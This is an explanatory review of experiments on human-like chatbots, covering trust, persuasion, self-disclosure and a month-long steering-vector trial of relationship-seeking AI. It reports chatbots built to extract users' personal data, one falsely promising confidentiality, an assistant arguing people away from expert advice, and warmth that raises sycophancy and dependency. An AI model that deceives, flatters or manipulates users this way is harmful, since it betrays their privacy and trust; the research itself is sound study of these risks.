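Warmth has a clearer effect on trust, though competence matters more. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, studied 115 people with an average age of 21. They instructed a Google model to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, and 58 of the participants tried every combination. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6. Warmth also raised perceived human-likeness by 1.3 points, but competence had no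 detectable effect on it.

The other 57 participants used versions of the chatbot that differed in empathy. A chatbot that seemed to share the user's feelings came across as more human but no more trustworthy, while one that seemed to understand those feelings scored about half a point higher on trust. The gains from warmth and empathy levelled off, with no detectable difference in trust between medium and maximal levels. A company could probably tone down an effusive chatbot without making people trust it less, at least in a short conversation.

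*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) helps explain why surveys often link human-likeness to trust more strongly than experiments do. In the study, 1,256 people asked a chatbot for investment advice. The chatbot was called "David" or "bot#156", had a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, and wrote in a human or mechanical style. None of these cues, alone or together, had a significant effect on trust. But participants who saw the chatbot as more human also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for emotional trust.

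Reani and colleagues interpret the correlation between seeing a chatbot as human and trusting it as evidence that the perception produces the trust. The correlation could equally arise because people who trust a chatbot then see it as more human, or because some people give generous ratings to everything. Random assignment would separate these explanations, but here the randomized comparison showed no effect on trust.

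The experiment was a weak test, though, because the most human-like version was rated only about 0.35 standard deviations more human-like than the most mechanical one. If the correlation between perceived human-likeness and emotional trust were entirely causal, that difference would raise emotional trust by about 0.2 standard deviations, which a comparison between two groups of roughly 157 people could easily miss.

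*From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot whose personality users could choose. Sixty people set eight sliders for traits such as decency, vibrancy and subservience, and could adjust one slider after each exchange. They talked to the chatbot about a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a difficult team project. Their trust averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale before the study and 3.85 afterwards.

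The researchers attribute the rise partly to the chatbot's human-like qualities, but the study cannot establish this. The first questionnaire asked about AI in general and the second about this chatbot, so people may have rated a chatbot they had just enjoyed using above AI as a whole. There was also no comparison group using a chatbot with a fixed personality, and a quarter of the participants said that moving the sliders had little impact.

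Older studies were more favourable to the idea that human-likeness creates trust. Waytz and colleagues (2014) compared people who drove a car themselves, people whose car drove itself, and people whose self-driving car also had a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. According to Cohn and colleagues' summary, people trusted Iris most and the ordinary car least. The two self-driving cars differed only in their human-like cues, so comparing them tests the combined effect of those cues, but it cannot separate the effects of the name, the gender and the voice.

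A meta-analysis by Blut and colleagues (2021) pooled studies of physical robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service. Kara's essay for an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich cites it as finding that human-like communication tends to make such systems more usable and likeable. These are customers' impressions, though, and someone can like a chatbot without acting on what it says.

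The comparison has also changed since 2014, when the control for Iris was a silent, unnamed car. A language model without its name and emojis still converses fluently, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues note that GPT-4o is highly sociable by default. Recent experiments therefore compare a human-like system with a slightly more human-like one, and they cannot establish how much trust comes from fluent language itself.

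### Following the advice

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) compared a human-like voice, with audible breaths and hesitations, to a flat, mechanical one. The 81 participants read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses, listened to a recommendation presented as coming from an AI and chose again. They rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy, though no more competent, without a matching increase in their reliance on its recommendations.

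When the chatbot's recommendation contradicted their diagnosis, participants switched in 45.7% of cases, and the human-like voice made no detectable difference. That estimate is very imprecise, however. Measured in odds, the effect of contradiction could have been anywhere from a third as strong to 39 times as strong with the human-like voice. The result for confidence is firmer. Agreement raised participants' confidence by about one point on a seven-point scale, so a chatbot that agrees with a mistaken diagnosis can make people surer of it. Disagreement barely lowered confidence, and any difference between the voices was small.

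In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested whether warmth helps an AI persuade people to go against expert advice. They told 407 people in Britain about an invented city, Harborview, where experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a flood-barrier project. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and then decided again. The warm version of the assistant praised their questions and used emojis. A tailored version explained its points in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

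The plain assistant persuaded people most. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each reduced the shift in confidence away from the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. An assistant that was both warm and tailored was about as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade. Emojis may also have made the assistant seem less competent. However, "Great question" followed by an emoji is a crude form of warmth, and participants already considered the neutral assistant fairly warm.

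The researchers detected no effect of the assistant's style on decisions. Of the people who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they used. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered without an assistant, so some might have changed their minds anyway. Still, only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it. A chatbot apparently doesn't need to act like a friend to steer people on a subject they know little about.

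Participants who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but followed it more often. Those who felt more emotional trust in the assistant moved less far from the experts. These are correlations, and the researchers measured trust after the decision, but they do not support the idea that emotional closeness makes people easier to persuade.

### Doing what the machine asks

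None of these experiments had a chatbot ask for something that mainly benefited its owner, such as a purchase or a subscription. The Harborview assistant urged people to reconsider but did not tell them what to decide. In the money game, participants chose how much to send without any request from the chatbot. Evidence on compliance therefore has to come largely from studies of machines other than chatbots.

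Gambling is the most worrying case. Riva and colleagues (2015) found that people gambled more on a slot machine after reading a description of it in human terms. This is closer to the critics' concern than any rating of trust, because gambling more can cost the player money and benefit the machine's owner. The effect of human features may depend on the gambler. Reani and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and McGill in which human eyes on gambling machines made people who felt powerful see less risk and people who felt powerless see more.

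Compliance can also benefit the user. Kara cites research in which elderly patients were more likely to keep up their exercises when a sociable, human-like robot guided them. The result may not carry over to text chatbots, which lack a robot's physical presence. Yazan and colleagues cite work on a chatbot that asked for charitable donations. People who found it warmer gave more, but its warmth may not have caused the giving, since generous people may also give higher ratings.

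### When human-likeness lowers trust

A human-like appearance can lead people to expect more than the system delivers. A customer who meets a named assistant with a friendly face may expect it to understand a complaint as a person would. If it then gives the same useless answer twice, the customer feels let down as if by a person, whereas a plain menu would only have been annoying. *Humanizing Machines* cites research in which a single failure by a human-like system led to more anger and lower satisfaction.

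People can feel uneasy about an agent that looks almost but not quite human, even before anything fails. This effect is called the "uncanny valley". Reani and colleagues cite a banking experiment that changed only an agent's appearance, from machine-like to human-like. The change affected how risky the interaction seemed, but the relationship was not linear, and the most human-like designs could make the interaction seem riskier.

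Friendliness can also be wrong for the task. Reani and colleagues point out that an informal style may make a financial adviser seem less professional. In their experiment, people who said they knew more about finance saw more risk in the investment when the chatbot seemed more human to them. This direct link did not appear among people who said they knew little. If this pattern is general, the people least able to judge the advice are also less likely to be put off by human-like design.

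Backlash from disappointed users gives companies a reason to make their systems seem only as human as their abilities justify. But it does little to protect them from a chatbot that works well while serving someone else's interests, because users see nothing go wrong. The backlash should also weaken as models improve and disappoint people less often.

### The limits of short experiments

Random assignment can show that a cue caused a difference, which surveys and posted screenshots cannot. But it shows this only for the cue, people and length of time tested. Participants typically spent about twelve minutes on the whole Harborview study. A user who has confided in an AI companion for a year has had time to form habits and an attachment, which only longer trials can measure.

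The stakes were also low. Harborview was fictional, the symptoms belonged to imaginary patients, and participants in the money game risked only a bonus. A frightened person with a real lump might rely on a reassuring voice, or ignore it and call a doctor. Ethical rules make such situations hard to study. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues deliberately kept to harmless topics, and Kadambi and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a psychiatric disorder. Experiments therefore tend to leave out the people and conversations that worry critics most.

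Averages can also hide a small group of strongly affected users. Suppose a human-like chatbot raised trust by one standard deviation in one user out of twenty and had no effect on the others' trust. Average trust would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations, less than a third of the smallest effect that the 2,400-person experiment could reliably detect.

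## Experiments on what people reveal to human-like chatbots

A company can profit from what people tell its chatbot about themselves, even if nobody follows the chatbot's advice. Experiments on self-disclosure, or sharing personal information about oneself, therefore test the surveillance argument more directly than experiments on trust do. Warm, responsive machines often get people to open up, but people also open up when they believe no human is listening. In one large experiment, chatbots that just kept asking questions collected more personal information than empathetic ones did.

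### Reciprocity

When one person shares something personal, the other often shares something in return. Psychologists call this reciprocity and consider it one of the ways people become close. Two strangers start with small talk, move on to riskier subjects, and trust each other a little more after each exchange.

Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, found that consumers were more likely to reveal intimate information to a computer that had first disclosed something about itself. They reciprocated even though the computer risked nothing by disclosing. The sequence of the exchange also affected what they revealed. In Moon's second experiment, an intimate exchange also affected how consumers behaved in later interactions, so this kind of disclosure could be useful to a seller even if the seller never stored the answers.

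Later work suggests that the chatbot's disclosures have to be relevant. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) analysed 170 conversations in which people talked to GPT-4o about their career worries. One version of the chatbot had no persona. A second made brief, generic remarks such as "I've felt that too". A third played someone who had been through a similar problem, so a computer science student might talk to a young graduate who had struggled to get into AI research. When this third version made a deep disclosure, the user's next reply was also deeply personal 62% of the time, compared with 25% after its other remarks. The second version's generic disclosures made no such difference.

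These percentages don't show that the tailored persona led people to reveal more overall. People who talked to the chatbot without a persona gave deeply personal replies 38% of the time. To match that, the tailored version would have needed to make deep disclosures in more than a third of its turns. It may also have told its most personal stories when the conversation was already personal. Its past was invented, so any closeness was based on a shared experience that did not exist.

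Human-like design may also lead people to reveal more by making them worry less about privacy. In 2020, Ischen and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam tested this by comparing a human-like chatbot, a machine-like chatbot and a website with about 230 people. Participants perceived the human-like chatbot as more human than the machine-like one, and those who saw a chatbot as more human had fewer privacy concerns and disclosed more, as AIhub's *I am here to assist you today how we respond to chatbots* (2021) also reports. The researchers controlled which version people used but not how human it seemed to them, so the links from perception to privacy concerns and disclosure are correlations.

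However, participants found the website as human-like as the human-like chatbot, which had no advantage over it. Ischen (2022) later concluded in a dissertation that interactive websites may be able to seem as human-like as conversational agents. If so, a company that wants people to disclose more may not need a chatbot.

### Questions, help and empathy

The largest of these experiments used chatbots that the researchers had set up to collect personal information. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, combined three open language models with four strategies to make twelve chatbots. They randomly assigned 502 people to talk to one chatbot each, about any subject they liked. Participants knew only that the study was about their experience of the chatbot, and learned the study's real purpose afterwards.

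The benign chatbot was not instructed to collect personal information. The direct chatbot openly asked for it throughout the conversation. The user-benefit chatbot first helped with whatever the person wanted and then asked for personal information. The reciprocal chatbot also helped and asked, but also offered empathy and emotional support, told short stories about other people's experiences, and assured users of confidentiality.

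Zhan and colleagues predicted that the user-benefit chatbot would collect the most personal information, because earlier research suggested that people trade privacy for practical benefits. They expected the reciprocal chatbot to seem the least risky of the three that collected data. They measured disclosure with software that counted personal details in 103 categories, from names and ages to health and finances. They also checked some of the answers against the recruitment platform's records and found 40 people who had given false details.

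| Strategy | Personal details disclosed | Perceived privacy risk | People found giving false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Almost none | Lower | 3 |
| Direct | Most, level with user-benefit | Higher | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most, level with direct | Higher | 17 |
| Reciprocal | More than benign, fewer than the other two | Lower | 4 |

Contrary to the first prediction, the chatbot that offered practical help collected no more data than the one that asked outright. This may be because the two strategies overlapped in practice. The direct chatbot helped the user before asking for data in 54% of its conversations, although nobody had instructed it to.

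The result for empathy matters more to the surveillance argument. People disclosed fewer details to the reciprocal chatbot than to the user-benefit chatbot, which was essentially the same but without the added warmth. The two asked for personal data about equally often, so comparing them isolates the effect of warmth better than comparing either with the benign chatbot, which rarely asked for anything.

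Zhan and colleagues nevertheless call reciprocity the "clear winner", because people found it less risky and reported giving it less false information. They trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the benign one. Participants expressed discomfort in 34% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the user-benefit chatbot, but none reported discomfort with the reciprocal one. One person who wanted advice on changing jobs had to repeat the question after the user-benefit chatbot asked for a name and age. The reciprocal chatbot's questions usually followed from what the user had just said. When one person wanted honeymoon advice, it asked how the couple had met, and the person said their mother opposed the marriage.

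A company may well prefer ten true answers to fifteen unreliable ones, but the paper does not report how many true details each strategy collected. It is therefore unclear whether the reciprocal chatbot gained more in accuracy than it lost in volume. The count also treats a home country and a family quarrel as similar items, which could understate how much empathy led people to reveal. The one available comparison shows little sign of this. With the largest model, 91% of people who used the reciprocal chatbot volunteered details beyond basic demographics, such as family circumstances or health problems, compared with 93% of those who used the user-benefit chatbot.

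It is also unclear how much of the reciprocal chatbot's low perceived risk came from its empathy. The chatbot also told people that what they said was confidential while it collected their data, and that false promise could reassure people even in a cold, mechanical style. Combining empathy with a false promise is a clear example of dishonest anthropomorphism. The researchers would need to test empathy without the promise to know whether an honest, empathetic chatbot has the same effect.

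Conversation seems to have mattered more than warmth. Zhan and colleagues offered 50 other people a more personalised chat if they filled in an optional form with personal details. Only 12 filled in any of it, and 4 of those gave false information. With the largest model, 39 of 40 people disclosed something to the user-benefit chatbot and 40 of 43 to the reciprocal one. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited the form group separately and the form had a skip button, which made it easy to refuse. Still, disclosure rates differed far more between the form and either chatbot than between the two chatbots.

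People also revealed more when the chatbot kept asking. The largest model collected more personal information than the two smaller ones, and participants complained that it asked for too much, although they did not consider it a greater privacy risk. One of the smaller models usually stopped asking after two or three exchanges and after that just answered questions. All three models are weak by current standards, so a company could now build a chatbot that more reliably follows instructions to collect personal information and asks more tactfully.

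The most common disclosures were age, hobbies and country, which many companies can already learn in other ways. The experiment shows that chatbots can extract personal details. The surveillance argument also depends on those details helping someone predict or influence behaviour, which the experiment did not test.

### The "12.5 times" claim

King's College London announced in a press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), that malicious chatbots could get people to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. That figure does not appear in the paper, which shows the amounts in a chart without stating averages. The press release does not explain how the figure was calculated.

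Any such ratio would be unstable, because most people told the benign chatbot almost nothing. If a malicious chatbot collected ten details per person, that would be ten times as many as a benign chatbot that averaged one, and twenty times as many as a benign chatbot that averaged 0.5. The ratio doubles, although the difference between the chatbots grows only from 9 details per person to 9.5.

The press release's 12.5-fold figure is weak evidence about human-likeness, whichever chatbots it compares, because the benign chatbot differed from the others mainly in that it rarely asked for personal information. Readers could easily attribute the whole increase to empathy, since the press release then describes the reciprocal chatbots as the most effective. If the figure compares the four strategies, it must come from the direct or user-benefit chatbots, which collected the most. If it compares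 individual chatbots, it could conceivably come from either the user-benefit or the reciprocal chatbot on the largest model, which an appendix to the paper names as the two most successful at eliciting disclosures.

Euronews (2025) similarly reported that people were more likely to share personal information with chatbots that first used empathy or emotional support. This is true compared with the benign chatbot but not the direct one. *Beware of IA chatbots!* (2025), from the other university involved, Universitat Politècnica de València, is more careful. In it, José Such, one of the researchers, says that users notice something odd about some strategies but follow the social ones naturally. His account matches the findings on discomfort and perceived risk and does not rely on a multiplier.

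### Who people think is listening

Older research from the University of Southern California suggests a different conclusion. In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues had people do a simulated medical intake interview with a computer-generated "virtual human". According to Hatmaker's *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*, the researchers recruited 239 adults and varied what they told participants about the interviewer. People who thought they were talking only to a computer were more honest and less afraid of disclosing. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* quotes the researchers as attributing this to "the sense that no one is observing or judging". USC Today reports that the effect held regardless of how embarrassing the symptoms were.

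Lucas and colleagues varied whether people believed an unseen human was involved, but a human-like interviewer conducted the conversation in either case. The result shows that this belief can inhibit people, and leaves open whether a less human-like machine would have drawn more disclosure.

In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues separated the effect of who controlled the virtual human from the effect of who participants believed controlled it. A person operated it for some participants, and software ran it for others. Independently of this, the researchers told participants either that a person was in control or that a computer was. Those who believed it was a computer reported less resistance to disclosing and made less effort to create a good impression. Whether a person or software was actually in control affected only how usable participants found the system.

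Some participants therefore spoke freely to a hidden human operator because they thought they were talking to a machine. Users of commercial chatbots could make a similar mistake. They may know that software writes the replies but wrongly infer that no person will read the conversation. A notice that says "you are talking to an AI" would not correct this inference, and might encourage disclosure by reassuring people that nobody is judging them.

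A human-like face can make people disclose less even when no person is involved. Pickard and Roster (2020) compared a human interviewer, a computer agent with a human-like face and an agent with no face. People disclosed more to the faceless agent than to either of the others, and disclosure to the human and to the agent with a face did not differ significantly. This comparison comes close to testing whether people confide in machines because they seem human or because no human is there. The results favor the second explanation, at least for faces. They also agree with the career-guidance experiment that Calo described, in which a talking face reduced disclosure.

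Human-like language, unlike human-like visual cues, seems to make people disclose more. In a 2015 experiment by Sah and Peng, people told a website more when its wording was human-like. Visual human-like cues made them more conscious of how they appeared to others, and they told it less. *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues* (Chen, Li and Ham, 2024) summarises this experiment and the previous one, and reports a new one in which people were more willing to disclose to a chatbot with a conversational style than to one with a mechanical style. They were also more willing when the chatbot's appearance matched its style. However, the new experiment used hypothetical scenarios, and people often say they would share more or less than they really do.

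The pattern has exceptions. Chen and colleagues list one experiment in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that looked more human, and another in which a more human-like profile picture had no significant effect. Cox and Ooi found in 2022 that formal language from a chatbot may encourage people to disclose sensitive health information, perhaps because they expect medical questions to sound professional.

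In *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs*, Cox (2025) argues that fear of judgement connects many of these findings. People appear to disclose less when a chatbot's face or exact recall of earlier remarks makes them feel that someone is there. Cox also describes users who did not feel judged by a chatbot with no memory between sessions. One compared it to keeping a journal with helpful prompts. Memory therefore poses a problem for companion apps, because users also take it as evidence of care.

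### A robot that repeated other people's conversations

Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Small Talk to Rapport*, tested reciprocity with a machine that looks nothing like a person. Fifty people sorted plastic pipe fittings beside an industrial robot arm, which used a language model to make small talk for about 17 minutes. The robot revealed little about itself to half of them, and with the other half it referred to invented experiences, including conversations with other people.

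Participants revealed less about themselves to the more forthcoming robot, which suggests that reciprocity does not work with every talking machine. The odds that a participant's remark would be more revealing were about 37% lower with that robot, although participants spoke about as many words to both versions. The gap narrowed when the robot asked them a direct question.

Pineda and colleagues offer three explanations. Personal stories may have seemed out of place coming from an industrial arm. They may also have seemed fake. One participant said there was little point in exchanging favourite colours with a machine that had none. The robot may also have made people worry about who else would hear what they said. One participant stopped talking after concluding that "it's just gonna share what I say to like another worker later on".

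The third explanation is plausible because people normally judge whether someone can keep a secret by how they treat other people's secrets. But the evidence for it comes from a few interviews, and the experiment could not distinguish it from the other two. Even participants with the reserved robot raised privacy concerns, including one who wondered whether a boss could find out about complaints made to it. The result is also statistically fragile, with a p-value of 0.042 from a small, mostly young group. A better test would compare a robot that shares stories about itself with one that repeats what other people told it.

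That distinction may explain the conflict with Moon's results. Some participants did not regard the forthcoming robot's stories as self-disclosure. One complained that it repeated what others had told it but deflected questions about itself. Moon's computer offered information about itself, and the tailored persona in the experiment by Oh and colleagues claimed to have a past. The robot said much less about itself, and its repetition of what others had told it gave people a reason to distrust it as a listener.

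### Warmth without a witness

Most of these results are consistent with people weighing what they gain from disclosing against what they think the listener might do. Warm and relevant replies make disclosure more rewarding and the listener seem safer. People fear judgement when there is a human observer or a watching face, and they fear that what they say will leak when a machine repeats other people's conversations. Frequent questions increase the number of answers in any case, but people start to lie when the questions feel intrusive.

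On this account, "human-like" is too broad to predict how much people disclose. A text companion can sound like a friend but can't be shocked, gossip at work or bring up an embarrassing confession at a party. People may therefore tell it more than they would tell either a person or a plain machine. The reciprocal chatbot also fits this account, since people found it supportive and natural while knowing it was software.

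However, people's fears depend on the signs they can see, which may have little to do with where their data goes. Participants grew cautious around a robot whose past conversations were fictional, and relaxed with a chatbot that falsely promised confidentiality. The robot left them with a more accurate impression of the risks of confiding in a machine than the chatbot did, which lends some support to Calo's idea of using human-like cues to warn people about data collection.

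This account is still a hypothesis, because no experiment described here varied warmth, fear of judgement and fear of leaks together. Researchers could test part of it by giving people either a warm or a plain chatbot and telling half of each group that company staff may read the conversations. If warmth encourages disclosure by making people forget about the company, the warning should reduce disclosure more among people using the warm chatbot. If it does so mainly because people enjoy being understood, they may keep confiding even after the warning.

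The results could also change over time, and most of these experiments lasted a single session. A four-week trial that measured disclosure repeatedly is better suited to detecting such a change.

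## Month-long trials of attachment to AI

A month is long enough for a chatbot's novelty to wear off and for people to miss it when they lose access. In the largest trial of this length, people became more attached to a chatbot that behaved like a friend than to an impersonal one. The friend-like chatbot made them only slightly more comfortable sharing personal thoughts, and it did not improve their mental health or make them less lonely.

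In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults for four weeks. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute. The team tested "relationship-seeking" AI, which acts to build a personal bond with the user. It jokes, simulates emotion, claims experiences of its own, reveals more about itself over time and signals commitment to the user.

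### Setting the dose

A company can make a chatbot friendlier by giving it written instructions, but users can then ask it to stop. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who, partway through a conversation, asked the chatbot to act like a close friend or a plain tool. Models that relied on written instructions drifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. If a month-long trial had used these models, people given an impersonal chatbot could have made it warm by asking.

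The researchers therefore used a steering vector, a list of numbers added inside the model to push it towards some trait. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer before it produces a word. The steering vector is added to these numbers at a chosen layer. Kirk and colleagues made theirs from thousands of pairs of replies, with one friendly and one impersonal reply in each pair. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the impersonal ones more likely.

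The dose is how much of the vector the researchers added to the model, Meta's Llama 3.1. They added all of it at +1 and half at +0.5, left the model unchanged at 0, and subtracted half at -0.5 and all of it at -1. If a user mentioned a bad day at work, the model at +1 might say it had been thinking about her and hated to hear that, while the model at -1 might list ways to manage stress. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of friendliness rose steadily with the dose, and the replies stayed about equally coherent.

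Higher doses made the model not only friendlier but also more sycophantic, meaning it more often told users what they wanted to hear. Its average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a dose of -1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, though the trial used a narrower range of doses. Because both traits changed together, the trial can't separate the effect of human-like cues from the effect of being agreed with.

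Each participant got one dose for the whole month and talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned half of them to emotional and personal topics and half to debates about British policy. Independently, half had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started finished, and dropout did not differ between versions. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so comparisons between them are weaker evidence.

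### Attachment

Kirk and colleagues mainly compared the two positive doses ("warm" in the table) with the two negative ones ("cold"). Participants answered on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | What participants rated | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | How engaging the conversation partner was | +7.40 |
| Helpfulness | How helpful it was | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Separation distress | Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
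| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected and understood | +10.34 |
| Reliance | Wanting its advice between sessions, or acting on what it said | +2.71 |
| Self-disclosure | Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Friend or tool | Whether it seemed more like a friend | +14.48 |
| Future companionship | Likelihood of seeking AI companionship | +5.83 |

Most of these effects are modest. Someone who would have rated her sadness at 40 with the cold version would rate it at about 46 with the warm one. The comparison also overstates how much warmth matters in practice, because few companies choose between a friendly model and one that engineers have made colder than normal. Part of each difference may come from the cold version putting people off.

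Warmth had one of its smallest effects on self-disclosure. Comfort in sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 across all versions, compared with 42 to 50 for the other measures of attachment, so people were fairly comfortable confiding even in a cold chatbot. The topic mattered more than warmth. Participants who discussed emotional topics scored 6.7 points higher on comfort than those who discussed policy, and this gap grew from about 4 points in the first week to 9 in the last. Similarly, in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, persistent questions drew out more than empathy did. However, Kirk and colleagues report only how comfortable people felt, not how much they revealed.

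Warmth also changed what people believed about AI. Participants with the warm version were 11 points more inclined to say that AI seems conscious during interactions. They were also 4.9 points more inclined to believe that it really is conscious or has feelings, though most still thought it was not. A single session had no detectable effect on this second belief. This is some of the best evidence for the "dishonest" part of dishonest anthropomorphism, because participants knew from the start that they were talking to software, yet a month of simulated emotion still shifted their beliefs.

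Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of about +0.5, and people liked the model less at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, since a chatbot that gushes or claims a human past may be more than people will accept from a machine. A company that wanted attached users would therefore do better with a moderately friendly chatbot, which critics and regulators would also find harder to object to than an effusive one.

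Giving the chatbot a memory had surprisingly little effect. The researchers gave it summaries of earlier conversations, covering facts about the user, their feelings and any advice it had given. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember, participants gave an average rating of 84 with memory and 33 without. Memory also made the chatbot seem about 3 points more like a friend, but it had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful participants found the chatbot, or on their wellbeing.

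One explanation is that warmth already gives an impression of memory. Even when the chatbot remembered nothing, participants rated the warm version's memory 13 points higher than the cold version's. Legal limits on memory may therefore weaken attachment less than lawmakers hope. Still, a month of short chats leaves little to remember, and users of companion chatbots who treat recall as proof of care may have years of shared history with them.

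### Saying goodbye

People sometimes give warm answers about a warm chatbot because the questions invite them. To check the questionnaires against behaviour, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Some companion apps pressure users who try to leave, but this task tested only whether people wanted to say goodbye.

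Overall, 44% said goodbye. They had reported much more separation distress than the others (66 points compared with 36), which suggests that the questionnaire measured something real. The warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average. Goodbyes were most common at a moderate dose, but were also fairly common at -1, the coldest setting. People who said goodbye to the coldest version were more likely to regret it, as 15.8% felt more negative about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses.

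Kirk and colleagues also write that people were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session. This figure is an odds ratio, so the probability itself less than doubled. If 44% say goodbye after a month, the ratio implies that about 28% do so after a single session, even though they aren't paid for the extra time.

The trial also included tasks relevant to whether attached users are easier to influence. Every week, participants talked to the chatbot about donating part of a £5 bonus to charity and about whether to stay in the study. Kirk and colleagues left these results for a separate paper. The results matter a great deal to the critics' case, because the short experiments on persuasion gave little sign that friendliness makes people more compliant.

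### Liking and wanting

Researchers who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a person can keep opening an app long after it has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same split in how people responded to the chatbot.

The researchers measured liking after every conversation. In the first session, participants rated the warm version 11 points more engaging than the cold one. After that, the warm version's rating fell by 0.17 points per session, while the cold version's rose by 0.19. Over the 19 steps from session 1 to session 20, the warm version lost about 3.2 points and the cold one gained about 3.6, which cut the lead from 11 points to about 4.

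Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people growing to like the cold chatbot more. Liking for the warm version fell by only about 3 points out of 100, and people still found it more engaging than the cold version at the end.

Participants enjoyed the chatbot slightly less as the month went on, but they wanted it more. Separation distress, or sadness at stopping, was the researchers' main measure of wanting. It rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster at higher doses. People who had used the warm version were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, an effect that did not appear after a single session.

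This need not be unhealthy, since excitement also fades while attachment deepens in a good marriage. Kirk and colleagues accept the comparison but think the chatbot is different, because participants' sense of being understood also fell, by an average of 1.7 points a week and by more at higher doses.

People are often sad when something ends, which could explain much of the rise in sadness over the study. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid routine, and 93% of them said they had enjoyed the study. The claim that liking and wanting diverged depends on this rise. The ending cannot explain why the warm group was sadder than the cold group, since the study ended for both. The schedule also fixed how often people talked to the chatbot, so the researchers could not see whether anyone who "wanted" it more would have used it more.

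Kirk and colleagues then classified participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness about stopping rose or fell. Both rose in 45% of people and both fell in 18%. In another 14%, liking rose while sadness fell. In the remaining 23%, liking fell while sadness rose, which the paper describes as a signal of "dependency formation". For every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more fell into this last group. For every 11 people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional topics instead of neither, about one more did.

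"Dependency" is too strong a word for this. The main classification uses only the direction of change, so it includes someone who became slightly bored and slightly sadder. The trial did not show that anyone was emotionally dependent in the sense that worries clinicians, which is relying on the AI so much that it causes harm or crowds out other support.

### Wellbeing

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on loneliness, social connections, depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Scores for users of the warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 on social health. The margins of error rule out a benefit from warmth of more than about 0.05 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.10 for social health, so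 any average effect was tiny. But both groups used a chatbot, so this comparison can't show whether using one at all helps or harms.

Warmth improved people's mood by 2.5 points out of 100 immediately after a conversation, though this benefit shrank over the month. De Freitas and colleagues also found in their week-long experiment that the drop in loneliness after each chat became smaller as the days passed. Their favourable results are compatible with the flat monthly scores, since a conversation can relieve loneliness briefly without making someone less lonely a month later.

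Daily conversations about personal problems did not help either. Participants who had them ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with the single-session group suggests that the policy debates helped somewhat and the emotional conversations had no effect. Kirk and colleagues therefore describe the emotional conversations as a missed opportunity more than a harm. This is a reasonable guess, but it relies on comparing two groups that the researchers did not form at random.

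### A trend across 100 models

Commercial models have been moving towards the dose that produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and GPT-4.1 graded the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. The scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of +0.28, not far below the peak at +0.5. In another of their tests, a full unit of dose raised the score by about 2.4 points. If scores kept rising at the same pace, the median model would therefore reach the peak about half a year later.

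The measurement has limits. One language model graded the others, and it graded only single replies, which can't show how a chatbot behaves after weeks with the same person. The average also combines many developers' models, which may have changed at different rates.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that one cause is the usual practice of training models on preferences that people express after one short interaction, when warmth appeals most. In the trial, the warmer version's lead fell from 11 points after a day to 4 after a month. Training on early preferences could therefore favor warmth without any intent to exploit users. This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not examine how companies had trained these models.

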